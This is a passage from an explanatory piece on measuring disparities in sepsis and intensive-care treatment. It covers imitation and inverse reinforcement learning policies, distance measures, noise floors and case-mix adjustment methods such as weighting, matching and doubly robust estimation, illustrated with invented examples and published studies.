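Jeong and colleagues set out to make this comparison for sepsis. Besides the 9,306 MIMIC-IV encounters, they had a cohort of 54,594 patients whose sepsis began outside hospital, from Mass General Brigham, a New England hospital system. According to *Identifying Disparities in Sepsis Treatment using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 workshop abstract for the project, these records cover 12 hospitals and run from arrival in the emergency room to discharge. The records could therefore show differences in care before intensive care.

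The researchers planned to compare women with men, Black patients with White patients, patients with different insurance, and patients treated under different editions of the guidelines. To imitate clinicians, they used behavioural cloning and an adversarial imitation model, which trains two neural networks against each other. One network chooses treatments, and the other learns to distinguish those choices from clinicians' recorded choices. The first improves until the second can no longer reliably tell them apart. The researchers also planned to use inverse reinforcement learning.

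The published accuracy results are for cloning. A simple neural network predicted which of the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor clinicians chose, with an AUROC (the same measure as AUC) of 0.83. For exact doses, the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large ones, was 0.68 for fluids and 0.41 for vasopressors.

These scores show that the records contain enough information to predict much of what clinicians do, but they don't show that the policy is accurate enough for an audit. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks cases, so halving every predicted probability of a vasopressor wouldn't change it. But in the invented hospital, the men's policy would then predict 15% for the women instead of 30%, and the women would seem overtreated by 9 points. The RMSE is meaningful only when compared with the standard deviation of the doses, which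 is the RMSE of a model that always predicts the average dose. It also doesn't show whether a model tends to predict too much treatment or too little. An auditor needs the average signed error at each level of severity, and the paper doesn't break down its scores by sex or race.

Jeong and colleagues proposed measuring the distance between the policy's treatment and the recorded treatment with KL divergence, maximum mean discrepancy or Wasserstein distance. They left those measurements to future work, so the paper does not estimate how differently clinicians treated men and women who were equally ill. In its plots of average doses, which are not adjusted for case mix, women generally got less vasopressor than men. Fluid doses were similar for women and men until late in the stay, and the patterns differed between racial groups.

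The 2022 abstract had announced a comparison by sex and race, and another abstract from that year, *Identifying Disparities in Sepsis Treatment by Learning the Expert Policy*, described applying the learned policy to other groups of patients. Two years later the comparison was still future work, and no later version reporting the distances appears to have been published. The cross-group method for sepsis is therefore a worked-out proposal with a promising first step but no result.

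### What a distance leaves out

The three proposed measures work differently:

- **KL divergence** compares the probabilities that two distributions give to each action. For distributions p and q, it is the sum over actions of p × ln(p/q). Cloning already minimises a quantity of this kind: according to *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025), finding the policy with the smallest KL divergence from clinicians' behaviour is the same as making their recorded actions as probable as possible.
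- **Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** uses a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two treatments are. MMD² is the average similarity within the first set of treatments, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them.
- **Wasserstein distance** is the smallest average change in dose that would turn one set of doses into the other.

The choice between KL divergence and Wasserstein distance matters most for doses. KL divergence treats dose levels as unrelated labels, so moving patients from the top level to the one below can count as much as moving them to none. Wasserstein distance takes the size of the change into account. KL divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. It becomes infinite if p includes an action to which q gives zero probability, which could happen if a single woman got a treatment that the men's policy rules out.

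None of the three measures shows which group got more treatment. The table compares the 30% treatment rate that the men's policy predicts for the women with two hypothetical recorded rates. For KL divergence, p is the policy's prediction. For MMD, two actions have a similarity of 1 if they are the same and 0 if not.

| Measure | 24% of women treated | 36% of women treated |
|---|---|---|
| Policy minus record | +6 points | −6 points |
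| KL divergence | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| MMD | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In one case women got less than men would have, and in the other they got more, but the distances are the same or nearly the same. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) notes that MMD is a metric under mild conditions, so it is never negative and swapping the two distributions doesn't change it. An auditor who reports a distance should also report the signed difference.

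The signed difference has its own weakness, because opposite differences cancel. If clinicians treated 25% of the moderately ill women and 50% of the severely ill ones, the overall rate would be 30%, the same as the men's policy predicts. The signed difference would be zero, and so would any distance between the overall treatment rates, even though clinicians treated severely ill women 20 percentage points less often than severely ill men. To detect this, the auditor has to compare treatment within each level of severity, or measure the distance between the joint distributions of state and treatment.

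### Separating model error from a difference in care

The policy is an estimate of how clinicians treated group A, and any error in it becomes part of the measured difference. Some of that error is due to chance. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the 6-point difference in the example has a standard error of about 1.8 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.4 to 9.6. With 100 of each, the standard error is 5.8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

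Distances can't be negative, so chance pushes them above zero even when care is identical. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved a similar result for measures of how much a model's accuracy varies between groups. On average, the observed variance between groups equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups' results. Small groups inflate it most because their sampling variances are large. The usual remedy, recalculating the measure on many random resamples of the data, doesn't remove this inflation because resampling adds more noise. In one real dataset, differences that looked significant by standard methods were no longer significant after Lum and colleagues applied their correction.

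The size of a distance can't be judged on its own. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out that MMD values from different kernels are not comparable, and compares kernels with permutation tests instead. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains that in such a test, the researcher recalculates the distance under many random shuffles of the group labels to see what values to expect if the groups don't differ. Auditors of treatment policies have to shuffle labels only among similarly sick patients, because otherwise a significant result could just mean that one group was sicker.

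A simpler benchmark is to run the whole procedure on two random halves of one group, such as the men. The auditor fits a policy to one half, applies it to the other and records the difference. Because the halves differ only by chance, any difference must come from noise or from the model. Repeating this several hundred times gives a *noise floor*, the range of differences to expect when both groups get the same care. In the invented hospital, two halves of 500 men would differ by about 2 percentage points on average, ignoring the sign. The auditor should interpret a difference between men and women only if it is clearly above that range.

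The comparison between halves is fair only if its sample sizes match those of the main comparison. A policy fitted to 500 men is noisier than one fitted to 1,000, so comparing halves of a group of 1,000 men would overstate the noise in the main comparison. The auditor can fix this by using 500 men and 500 women in the main comparison too. The auditor also has to keep all of a patient's records in the same half, because splitting one man's hourly records between the halves would make them look more alike than two separate groups of patients would.

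Comparing random halves of one group misses errors that appear only when the case mix changes, because both halves have the same mix. Flexible models often pull their predictions towards the average. Suppose that the men's model predicts 25% for moderate shock and 62.5% for severe shock, instead of the true 20% and 70%. These errors cancel across the men, so the model predicts the correct average of 40%, and two random halves of the men would show no systematic difference. But 80% of the women have moderate shock, so the model predicts an average of 32.5% for them instead of 30%. This error raises the unexplained difference from 6 points to 8.5.

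The auditor can expose this error by sampling held-out men to match the women's case mix, 80% moderate and 20% severe. The true treatment rate in that sample would be 30% and the model would predict 32.5%, so the auditor would see the 2.5-point error before any woman's record entered the calculation.

Flachaire and Picard address the same problem mathematically. They explain that inserting a machine-learning prediction into the decomposition doesn't guarantee valid confidence intervals, so they add a correction based on a second model, which estimates how likely a patient with given characteristics is to belong to each group. The combined estimate converges on the right answer if at least one of the two models is correct. They also fit the models on different patients from those used to calculate the gap, so that overfitting doesn't distort the result. The correction has to suit the reference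 group. In their simulations, an unsuitable one produced confidence intervals that narrowed around a slightly wrong value as the sample grew. The correction also relies on weighting, which becomes unstable when some women have few comparable men.

### Single decisions and whole stays

The comparison so far takes each of B's recorded states as given and examines one decision at a time. But a patient's state at noon depends partly on her treatment at eleven, so an hour-by-hour comparison can miss much of the effect of an early delay.

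Suppose that among patients in shock who are not yet on a vasopressor, 50% of men and 40% of women start one each hour, and that everyone stays on the drug once started. The state includes whether the patient is already on it. The men's policy then differs from the women's care by 10 percentage points in each hour that a woman begins off the drug. After she starts, there is no difference, because the policy also predicts that treated patients will continue. Averaged over the first six hours, the difference is 4.0 points. But if the men and women all fall into shock at the same time, the women spend 7.4 points less of those six hours on the drug than the men do, so the hour-by-hour average shows only about half of the gap in treatment.

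Leaving current treatment out of the state would create a different problem. A woman whose blood pressure is normal because of the drug would look the same as one who never needed it, and the policy would predict too little treatment for her.

The loss is greater if delay makes patients sicker. A woman who should have received a vasopressor at one o'clock may be in severe shock by four. If clinicians treat men and women in severe shock alike, her care at that point matches the men's policy. Because the decomposition treats her severity as case mix, it includes the effect of the earlier delay in the explained part of the gap.

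Delays before hospital care can have the same effect. *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities* (2024) estimated that, assuming an average rate of progression, Black patients with heart failure had their first visit 3.0 years later in the course of the disease than White patients, and Asian patients 3.8 years later. An audit that began at that visit would treat the more advanced disease as a difference in illness, though part of it may reflect a difference in access to care.

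One remedy is to compare whole sequences of treatment, as *A health equity monitoring framework based on process mining* did for 4,481 female and 6,151 male intensive-care patients. One common sequence, which 1,538 patients followed, started with ventilation and then vasopressors, followed by stopping the vasopressors, stopping ventilation and discharge. The p-value for a difference between the sexes in the mix of sequences was 0.035, which is significant at the common 5% threshold but not at the 1% and 2.5% thresholds the researchers used. These sequences show the order of events, but two patients can follow the same one with very different doses and delays.

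The cross-group comparison can also cover a longer period if the auditor defines the state as the patient's condition at the onset of shock and the action as the total treatment over the next six hours. A model fitted to men predicts how many of those hours a man in the woman's condition would spend on a vasopressor, and the auditor subtracts the hours recorded for her. In the example above, this gives the full 7.4-point difference. It also keeps later deterioration out of the adjustment, so the effects of delayed treatment aren't adjusted away as differences in illness. However, the model doesn't account for legitimate reasons to change treatment during the six hours, such as bleeding or a quick recovery.

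In a simulation, the treatment can respond to such changes. The auditor starts from a woman's first recorded state and uses the men's policy to choose a treatment. A second model then predicts her next state, the policy chooses again, and so on. For the second model, Jeong and colleagues built a neural network that predicts the next state from the states and treatments of the previous three steps.

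Errors accumulate over the simulation. If the model overestimates blood pressure by 0.5 mm Hg at each step and the errors add up, the simulated pressure is 12 mm Hg too high after 24 steps. A woman whose pressure should be 60, below the usual target of 65, would have a simulated pressure of 72, and the policy would withhold a drug she needs. Jeong and colleagues warn that their model may be unreliable when patients or treatments differ from those it learned from. A cross-group comparison creates that situation because it gives women a pattern of treatment that clinicians used for men.

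An auditor can test the simulation by running the women's stays under a policy learned from women. The result should resemble their recorded care, and any mismatch shows how much error the simulation adds. The auditor can then compare the men's and women's policies inside the same simulation, instead of comparing simulated care with real records. This cancels errors that affect both results equally, but not errors that depend on the treatment.

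## Measuring every group's care against one shared policy

An auditor can learn one standard from all patients' care, score each recorded action by how far it falls short of that standard, and compare the average scores of every group in the records. The cross-group comparison handles only two groups at a time, and one of them must have enough patients to learn a policy from their care. A group of 150 is probably too small for that, but the auditor can still score its care against a standard learned from thousands of other patients.

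The shared standard could be a treatment guideline or an imitation policy fitted to all patients. An imitation policy shows how unusual an action was, but not how much it mattered. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues, 2024) used inverse reinforcement learning because the reward it infers measures the size of each departure from the standard.

### Learning one reward from everyone's care

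Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the version that Bovenzi and colleagues used, and first applied it to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. In a hospital, the equivalent of a route is a patient's course τ, the sequence of states and treatments during a stay. Let φ(τ) count the steps that the patient spent in each state, and let φ̃ be the average of those counts across the records. Many different patterns of care would produce the same averages. The method chooses the probability distribution p over courses that matches the averages and is otherwise as spread out as possible, meaning that it has the highest entropy H:

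> maximise H(p) = −Σ p(τ) log p(τ), subject to Σ p(τ) φ(τ) = φ̃

Maximising entropy avoids building in preferences that the records don't require. The solution has a simple form:

> p(τ) = exp(θ · φ(τ)) / Z

θ holds the reward for being in each state, so θ · φ(τ) is the total reward of the course. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two courses with the same total reward are equally likely, and a course whose total reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. Bovenzi and colleagues write the aim as H(p) − λ(expected φ − recorded φ), where λ sets how heavily a mismatch counts.

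To find θ, the algorithm starts with a guess and calculates how much time patients would spend in each state. It raises the reward of states that real patients were in more often than predicted, lowers the reward of the others, and repeats until the predicted and actual times agree. Because patients' response to treatment is partly random, the formula also multiplies by the probability of each change of state given the treatment. This is an approximation, because Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the randomness has a limited effect on behaviour, which is more plausible for taxi drivers than for doctors treating shock.

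### Scoring each decision

Once the reward R is known, the auditor can calculate the expected reward of any action and the *shortfall* of the one that clinicians chose:

> E(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) R(s′)
>
> L = (1/n) Σ [E(s, preferred action) − E(s, recorded action)]

E(s, a) is the average reward of the next state s′ after action a in state s. L is the average gap between the preferred and the recorded action over the n steps of a stay.

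In an invented example, the reward is 0.8 for a stable patient, 0 for one with low blood pressure and −0.6 for one in severe shock. A patient starts with low blood pressure and gets no treatment. At the next step she is in severe shock, and clinicians give a vasopressor.

| | Step 1: low blood pressure | Step 2: severe shock |
|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor: chance of stable, low, severe next | 60%, 30%, 10% | 40%, 30%, 30% |
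| Expected reward with vasopressor | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| No treatment: chance of stable, low, severe next | 30%, 40%, 30% | 10%, 30%, 60% |
| Expected reward with no treatment | 0.06 | −0.28 |
| Recorded action | no treatment | vasopressor |
| Shortfall | 0.36 | 0 |

Her average shortfall is 0.18. If the same omission were the only departure in a stay of 20 steps, the average would be 0.018, so an early mistake counts for less in a longer stay. Giving a drug that the standard advises against and withholding one that it favours can also produce the same shortfall, so the auditor has to report which actions caused it.

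Using one standard for everyone doesn't adjust for differences in case mix. Suppose that clinicians choose the second-best action in 20% of steps in every group, and that the shortfall from the best action is 0.05 in moderate illness and 0.40 in severe illness. The average shortfall is 0.024 for a group that is severely ill in 20% of its steps and moderately ill in the rest, and 0.038 for a group that is severely ill in 40%. The gap of 0.014 comes entirely from the difference in how often the groups are severely ill.

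### A racial difference in hypotension

Bovenzi and colleagues used MIMIC-IV data on 4,488 patients with hypotension (low blood pressure) and 6,224 with sepsis. For each condition, they sorted patients' measurements into 200 clusters, which served as the states. The hypotension model had four actions and the sepsis model five, including antibiotics and ventilation. The actions did not include doses.

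The researchers fitted the reward in two stages to limit the influence of poor care. They first fitted it to every stay. They then ranked the stays by how far treatment fell short under that reward, removed the worst half and fitted a second reward to the rest. They report that the main trends were the same when they kept 20% or 80% of stays.

Removal rates barely differed by race, insurance, language or marital status. The one significant exception was that the procedure removed Hispanic or Latino patients with sepsis more often than others. The researchers did not compare women with men.

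In hypotension, the change in reward loss after removal differed by 0.0098 between Black and White patients (p = 0.026), on a scale where a state's reward ranges from −1 to 1. Bovenzi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Black patients would gain more from consensus treatment. They found no significant racial difference in sepsis. In the paper's introduction, they report the racial finding as being in sepsis, but in the results and discussion they report it in hypotension.

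This is weak evidence of unequal treatment. The difference is smaller than the 0.014 that even-handed clinicians produced in the example above, and the researchers compared group averages without adjusting for severity or age. Neither model's state includes age, although Black patients in MIMIC-IV are typically younger than White patients. The difference between single and married patients was larger, at 0.0138. The researchers ran eight tests, for four patient characteristics in two diseases. The overall test for race in hypotension gave a p-value of 0.036, which misses the threshold of 0.00625 set by a standard correction for eight tests.

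Removal was also unrelated to death in hospital (p = 0.29 in hypotension and 0.51 in sepsis). Bovenzi and colleagues point out that death is a crude measure of care and that length of stay or the return of normal vital signs might be more informative. Until someone checks those outcomes, an auditor can't treat a departure from this consensus as harm.

The sepsis result is not good evidence of equal care either. Bovenzi and colleagues suggest that clearer guidelines leave less room for bias in sepsis, but their sepsis model was also cruder. It defined states with five measurements, versus 14 for hypotension, and left out lactate. Its rewards are hard to interpret as clinical goals. In the 25 states with the highest rewards after removal, patients were breathing 100% oxygen, which clinicians normally reserve for severe breathing failure. The hypotension rewards make more sense, because the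 lowest went to states with high lactate and signs of liver damage.

### One policy for maternal and other patients

An audit can also examine the shared policy itself. In *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment*, Carey, McInerney and colleagues (2022) asked whether one optimised policy behaves the same way for patients with pregnancy-related sepsis as for other patients. Clinicians disagree about whether to treat the two groups differently. Anecdotally, British clinicians use vasopressors less in pregnancy, possibly because they fear harming the baby or because the ward can't provide the drugs.

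The researchers rebuilt a published policy using MIMIC-III records and compared its recommendations for 74 maternal patients and 370 controls of the same sex and similar age. The groups were about equally ill, with average initial SOFA scores of 6.7 and 6.9. Clinicians had given the controls slightly more vasopressor. The policy's recommendations differed less between the two groups than the clinicians' treatments had.

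Carey and colleagues took this as a sign of fairness, presuming that both groups should get the same treatment unless evidence shows otherwise. They also warned that 74 patients are too few for a strong conclusion. In a group that size, a treatment rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The policy would also probably make similar recommendations for both groups if none of its inputs identified pregnancy. Pregnancy raises the normal white blood cell count, for example, so a policy that treats identical records identically could still be wrong for pregnant patients.

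### Whose care sets the standard

White patients made up 79% of Bovenzi and colleagues' sepsis patients and 86% of their hypotension patients, so the consensus is largely the care that White patients received. For example, if 86% of severely ill patients are White, and clinicians treat 70% of them and 60% of the others, the average treatment rate is 68.6%. White patients' rate differs from that average by 1.4 percentage points and other patients' rate by 8.6, so the minority's care looks like the anomaly even if 60% is the better rate. Giving the two groups equal weight would move the average to 65%, 5 points from each group's rate.

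Removing the stays that depart most from the consensus could increase the majority's influence, because the second fit might include even fewer minority patients. The similar removal rates suggest this was not a large problem in Bovenzi and colleagues' data.

Equal weighting can't reveal a bias that all clinicians share, such as trust in misleading pulse oximeter readings, because nobody departs from the consensus. A similar problem arises when one group dominates a state. If nearly all the patients in it are women, the usual care there is the usual care for women, and any undertreatment becomes the standard. Including sex or race among the state variables makes this more likely, because the algorithm can then separate the groups into different states.

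### Many rewards fit the same care

Even after ruling out trivial rewards such as zero everywhere, an auditor can't determine the reward from behaviour alone. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives two further reasons: multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which actions are best, and the recorded decisions may not be enough to distinguish two rewards that both explain them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards can fit equally well even with unlimited data. Maximum entropy narrows the choice by assuming that clinicians pick the higher-reward action more consistently when the difference in reward is larger.

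The ambiguity may not matter to someone who only wants a good policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one is good enough for that purpose. But an audit of shortfalls also depends on how much worse the other actions are. In the next example, two rewards both recommend a vasopressor in moderate and severe shock. Clinicians omit it for group A in 20% of moderate steps and 10% of severe ones, and for group B in 10% of moderate steps and 20% of severe ones. Both groups spend half their time in each condition.

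| | Cost of omission in moderate shock | Cost of omission in severe shock | Group A's average shortfall | Group B's average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.030 | 0.045 |
| Second reward | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.035 |

Group B seems to get worse care under the first reward, and group A under the second.

A shortfall may also reflect information missing from the records. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) assumed that clinicians' decisions were nearly optimal and asked how much unrecorded information would be needed to make them look that way. For hypotension in MIMIC-IV, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning matched 63% of recorded actions. The match rose to 89% when they let the reward vary between stays to represent what clinicians could see but the database could not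 record. A more flexible model would fit better even if clinicians had no such information, so the result doesn't show that their decisions were sound. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that the 37% of decisions the ordinary model failed to match were mistakes.

### How modelling choices change the standard

An auditor who uses an optimised policy as the shared standard faces similar uncertainty. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues trained versions of one type of sepsis policy on 7,956 MIMIC-III patients, varying the design. The table gives the share of steps in which each version recommended no vasopressor.

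| Version of the policy | No vasopressor |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with one-hour steps | 40% |
| Different neural network for summarising the patient's history | 23% |
| Earlier treatment left out of the state | 0% |
| Four-hour steps | 29% |
| Baseline with different random seeds | 27% to 48% |

Clinicians gave no vasopressor in 84% of the one-hour steps and 74% of the four-hour steps. The random seed only sets the network's starting values and has no clinical meaning, but changing it moved the result by 21 percentage points. The policies from different seeds had similar estimated value, so there was no good way to choose between them. For patients with SOFA scores below 5, the baseline policy and the version with a different network were five to seven times as likely as physicians to recommend a vasopressor. A group with milder illness would look badly undertreated if its care were measured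 against such a policy.

The choice of reward also affects the learned policy. Lu and colleagues found that long-term rewards led to more aggressive and less stable policies than a short-term one. Tan and colleagues changed only the reward, and their results suggest that rewards based on outcomes such as survival led to more aggressive treatment than a reward learned from discharge summaries. *medR* (2026) warns that even small changes in a reward's weights can greatly change the policy. Yet researchers typically build and evaluate these models with a single reward, according to *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*.

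The best time step also depends on the rest of the design. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps were the best and most stable overall when the researchers fixed their model of clinicians' behaviour before training, but the pattern changed when a neural network learned that behaviour during training. Longer steps exclude patients whose records are shorter than one step, so an auditor comparing step lengths should use the same patients for each.

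### Checking stability by refitting

Bovenzi and colleagues suggest fitting the reward from several random starting points and removing only the stays that rank near the bottom every time. An auditor can apply the same idea to the whole comparison:

1. Repeat every stage, from clustering to the group comparison, with perhaps 50 random seeds and the same data. This shows how much the group difference varies because of the algorithm alone.
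2. Repeat the process on random resamples of patients, which adds the variation due to chance in who was in the data.
3. Change one modelling choice at a time, such as the number of states, the time step, the reward, the share of stays removed or the weight of each group.
4. Put the shortfalls from different fits on a common scale, for example by dividing them by the average gap between the best and worst actions. Otherwise, a reward that is twice as large will double the group difference without changing the policy.
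5. Report the median group difference, its range and how often it changed sign.

An ordinary significance test on the scores from one fit doesn't account for this variation, because it treats the fitted reward as exact. If refitting the hypotension model gave racial differences anywhere from −0.005 to 0.025, the single value of 0.0098 would be weak evidence of a difference, however small its p-value.

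Some results may be too unstable to use. Carey and colleagues fitted their model ten times and ranked the patient characteristics that most influenced its recommendations. The importance scores varied so much between fits that the researchers decided the method was not useful for their evaluation.

Lu and colleagues suggest looking for recommendations shared by policies refit under many different settings. An auditor could limit the group comparison to decisions that fall short under at least 90% of the refit policies, then ask clinicians to review a sample without seeing the patients' sex or race. A gap between groups in those decisions would not depend on a single fit, although every refit would still use the same incomplete records.

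## Adjusting for differences in illness between groups

Whether an auditor uses one group's policy or a shared standard, a difference in illness can look like a difference in treatment. The two were easy to tell apart in the invented hospital because shock was either moderate or severe and nothing else about the patients mattered. Real patients differ in dozens of ways. Statisticians have several methods for making such groups comparable, which largely agree in simple cases but fail in different ways in harder ones.

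### Stratifying and weighting

*Stratification* means sorting patients into cells by illness, comparing the treatment of men and women within each cell, and averaging the differences. The men's policy in the invented hospital did this with two cells. It predicted a vasopressor for 30% of the women, and 24% got one. Stratification needs no assumptions about how illness affects treatment, but adding characteristics soon leaves too few patients in each cell. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 cells, which is more than the hospital's 1,000 women.

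*Weighting* reaches the same 30% by changing how much each man counts. Moderate shock affects 80% of the women and 60% of the men, so each moderately ill man gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33. Severe shock affects 20% of the women and 40% of the men, so each severely ill man gets a weight of 0.5.

| | Men | Weight | Weighted number of men | Weighted number given a vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
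| Moderate | 600 | 1.33 | 800 | 160 (20%) |
| Severe | 400 | 0.5 | 200 | 140 (70%) |
| All | 1,000 | | 1,000 | 300 (30%) |

When adjusting for many characteristics, the auditor fits a model for the *propensity score* e(s), which here is the probability that a patient in state s is a woman. Each man in state s then gets a weight of e(s) / (1 − e(s)), the odds that a patient in that state is a woman. Among moderately ill patients, 800 of 1,400 are women, so each man's weight is 800/600, or 1.33 again.

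If the model for e(s) is wrong, the weighted men won't resemble the women. The auditor can check this before looking at any treatment, usually with the standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Choi (2024), in *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities*, treats anything above 0.1 as a warning, while *Racial Disparities in Length of Stay Among Severely Ill Patients* used a looser cut-off of 0.20. For scale, *Sex differences in the SOFA score of ICU patients with sepsis* reports average scores of 7.5 for women and 7.8 for men in Swiss intensive care, with a standard deviation of 3.6. The standardised difference is 0.08, below both cut-offs. But groups with matching averages can still differ in how characteristics are combined. The weighted men could have the women's average age and average lactate even if high lactate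 occurred mainly in old men and young women.

### Regression and matching

The most common method is to fit a regression model that predicts treatment from sex and illness together. The term for sex measures the difference in treatment, usually as an odds ratio if the treatment is yes-or-no. In moderate shock, the women's odds of a vasopressor are 15 to 85 and the men's are 20 to 80, which gives an odds ratio of 0.71. In severe shock it is 0.64. A model with a single term for sex gives one odds ratio between these two, so it doesn't show how the gap varies with severity.

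Ben-Michael, Feller and colleagues (2022) explain in *Estimating Racial Disparities in Emergency General Surgery* that linear regression is also a form of weighting. Its prediction for one group is a weighted sum of the other group's results, and some of the weights can be negative. A man with a negative weight who got a vasopressor would lower the estimated treatment rate for men, which makes no sense as a comparison of similar patients. Negative weights occur when the model extends a trend beyond the patients it has. In data on about 690,000 emergency surgery patients, the negative weights added up to 15% of the number of Black patients. The figure was over 100% at several hospitals and was highest at hospitals with few Black patients. Forbidding negative weights prevents this extrapolation but leaves the groups less well balanced.

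*Matching* pairs each woman with a man who is about equally ill. The invented hospital has 800 moderately ill women and 600 moderately ill men, so if each man can be matched only once, 200 women are left unmatched. The gap among the pairs is then 6.25 points instead of 6, because the matched women are sicker on average than the women as a whole. Allowing men to be matched more than once brings the gap back to 6 points, but the result may then depend heavily on a few men.

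Matching balances only the characteristics that researchers match on. O'Brien and Schrock (2025), in *Sepsis Presentation, Interventions, and Outcome Differences Among Men and Women*, studied 920,160 emergency patients with sepsis, matched by age, race, existing illnesses and source of infection. Women received vasopressors slightly less often than men (16.5% versus 17.6%, an odds ratio of 0.92). The ratio was 0.87 before the researchers also matched on urinary infections, which are more common in women and tend to have better outcomes. The researchers had no severity score to match on, and the women had lower lactate and fewer deaths, so the women may have been less ill. The large sample makes the estimate very precise but does not correct for any difference in severity.

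### Doubly robust estimation

A *doubly robust* estimate, such as the one Flachaire and Picard use, combines a treatment model with weights and needs only one of them to be right. To estimate how often men with the women's case mix would get a vasopressor, the auditor calculates:

> mean over women of π_A(s) + weighted mean over men of [a − π_A(s)]

The second term averages the model's errors on men, giving most weight to men who resemble the women. The men's model that predicted 25% for moderate shock and 62.5% for severe shock, instead of 20% and 70%, gave an estimate of 32.5% for the women. Its errors are −5 points in moderate shock and +7.5 points in severe shock. Weighted to the women's case mix, they average 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 7.5 = −2.5 points, and adding this to 32.5% brings the estimate back to 30%.

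If the model had been right and the weights wrong, the errors would have averaged zero, so the correction would have done no harm. If both are wrong, the method offers no protection. With equal weights for all men, the errors cancel and the estimate stays at 32.5%.

*Targeted maximum likelihood estimation* corrects the model's predictions before averaging them. It shifts all the predicted log-odds by the same amount until the weighted errors average zero, then averages the new predictions over the women. Because the shift is in log-odds, every probability stays between 0 and 1. In this example the predictions become 22.6% and 59.4%, which average 30% over the women. The prediction for severe shock is now further from the true 70%, so an auditor who wants the gap at each level of severity needs a separate correction for each.

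*Potential source of bias in AI models* (2025) applied the method to lactate testing in 15,601 MIMIC-IV patients with sepsis. Black patients had slightly higher odds of being tested on the first day (odds ratio 1.19, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.34). Among patients tested that day, women had about 6% fewer repeat tests than men, so their recorded lactate will be out of date slightly more often.

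### Patients with no counterpart

None of these methods can compare patients who have no counterpart in the other group. Suppose the invented hospital also has 100 men, but no women, in refractory shock, which standard treatment fails to reverse. If all 100 got a vasopressor, the men's recorded treatment rate rises to 500 out of 1,100, or 45.5%.

Applying the men's policy to the women still gives 30%, because no woman enters refractory shock and the 100 men in that state get a weight of zero. Applying the women's policy to the men now requires guessing how clinicians would treat women in refractory shock, since the records contain none. The predicted rate for the men is 30.0% if clinicians would treat none of these women and 39.1% if they would treat all of them, so the unexplained difference is between 6.4 and 15.5 points.

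A regression fills this gap by extrapolating, and its output doesn't show that it did. The women's treatment rates are 15% and 60% at the first two levels of severity, so a straight line predicts 105% at the third. A logistic model predicts 93%, which looks more plausible but has no more evidence behind it.

The formal condition, called *overlap*, is that every kind of patient in the group under study must also occur in the comparison group. An auditor can look for failures by counting patients at each level of severity and plotting the propensity scores of both groups. Very large weights are another sign. If only two women were in refractory shock, weighting the women to resemble the men would give each of the two a weight of 50, compared with 0.75 for a moderately ill woman. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², would fall from 1,002 women to 194, and the treatment of just one of the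 women in shock could move the result by 4.5 points.

The usual remedy is trimming, or dropping patients without counterparts. Without the 100 men, the women's policy again gives an unexplained difference of 7 points, but the result no longer covers the sickest men. *Overlap weights*, which Choi also uses, do this gradually by weighting each patient by the probability of belonging to the other group. They give 6.4 points here, for a population with a case mix between the men's and the women's. Trimming is risky if the women are missing because of unequal care. For example, if women in refractory shock die on ordinary wards because nobody sends them to intensive care, trimming discards the patients for whom the difference matters most. The auditor should report how many patients were trimmed and who they were.

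### Which differences to remove

To make groups comparable, auditors must decide which differences between them justify different care. *Unequal Treatment*, a 2003 report by the US Institute of Medicine, gives the best-known answer. It defines a disparity as a racial or ethnic difference in the quality of care that is not due to clinical need, patients' preferences, the appropriateness of the treatment or access-related factors.

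The Institute of Medicine report gives insurance and income as examples of access-related factors, so read literally, its definition does not count a gap as a disparity if the gap arises because one group is poorer. Many later researchers read the definition more broadly. They adjust for health but not for income, education or insurance, so the measured gap includes differences that arise through those factors. *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (2026), on dementia diagnosis, cites the definition with no exception for access. An auditor who cites the report should say which reading they are using.

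The choice of adjustment can change the sign of the result. Choi compared how often 920 Black and 4,460 White intensive-care patients got a right heart catheter, a tube that measures pressures in the heart. Black patients got one less often, by 1.86 percentage points. Among patients with the Black patients' characteristics, adjusting for health, income and education together reversed the gap to 1.51 points in Black patients' favour. Choi's own method weights patients on all these characteristics, then divides by weights based on income and education alone. This balances health among people of similar income and education but leaves the two groups' income and education unchanged. With this method, the gap was 0.35 points against Black patients. None of the three figures was statistically distinguishable from zero, so they do not show that a disparity existed. The catheter also turned out to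 have no general benefit, so getting one less often may have done no harm.

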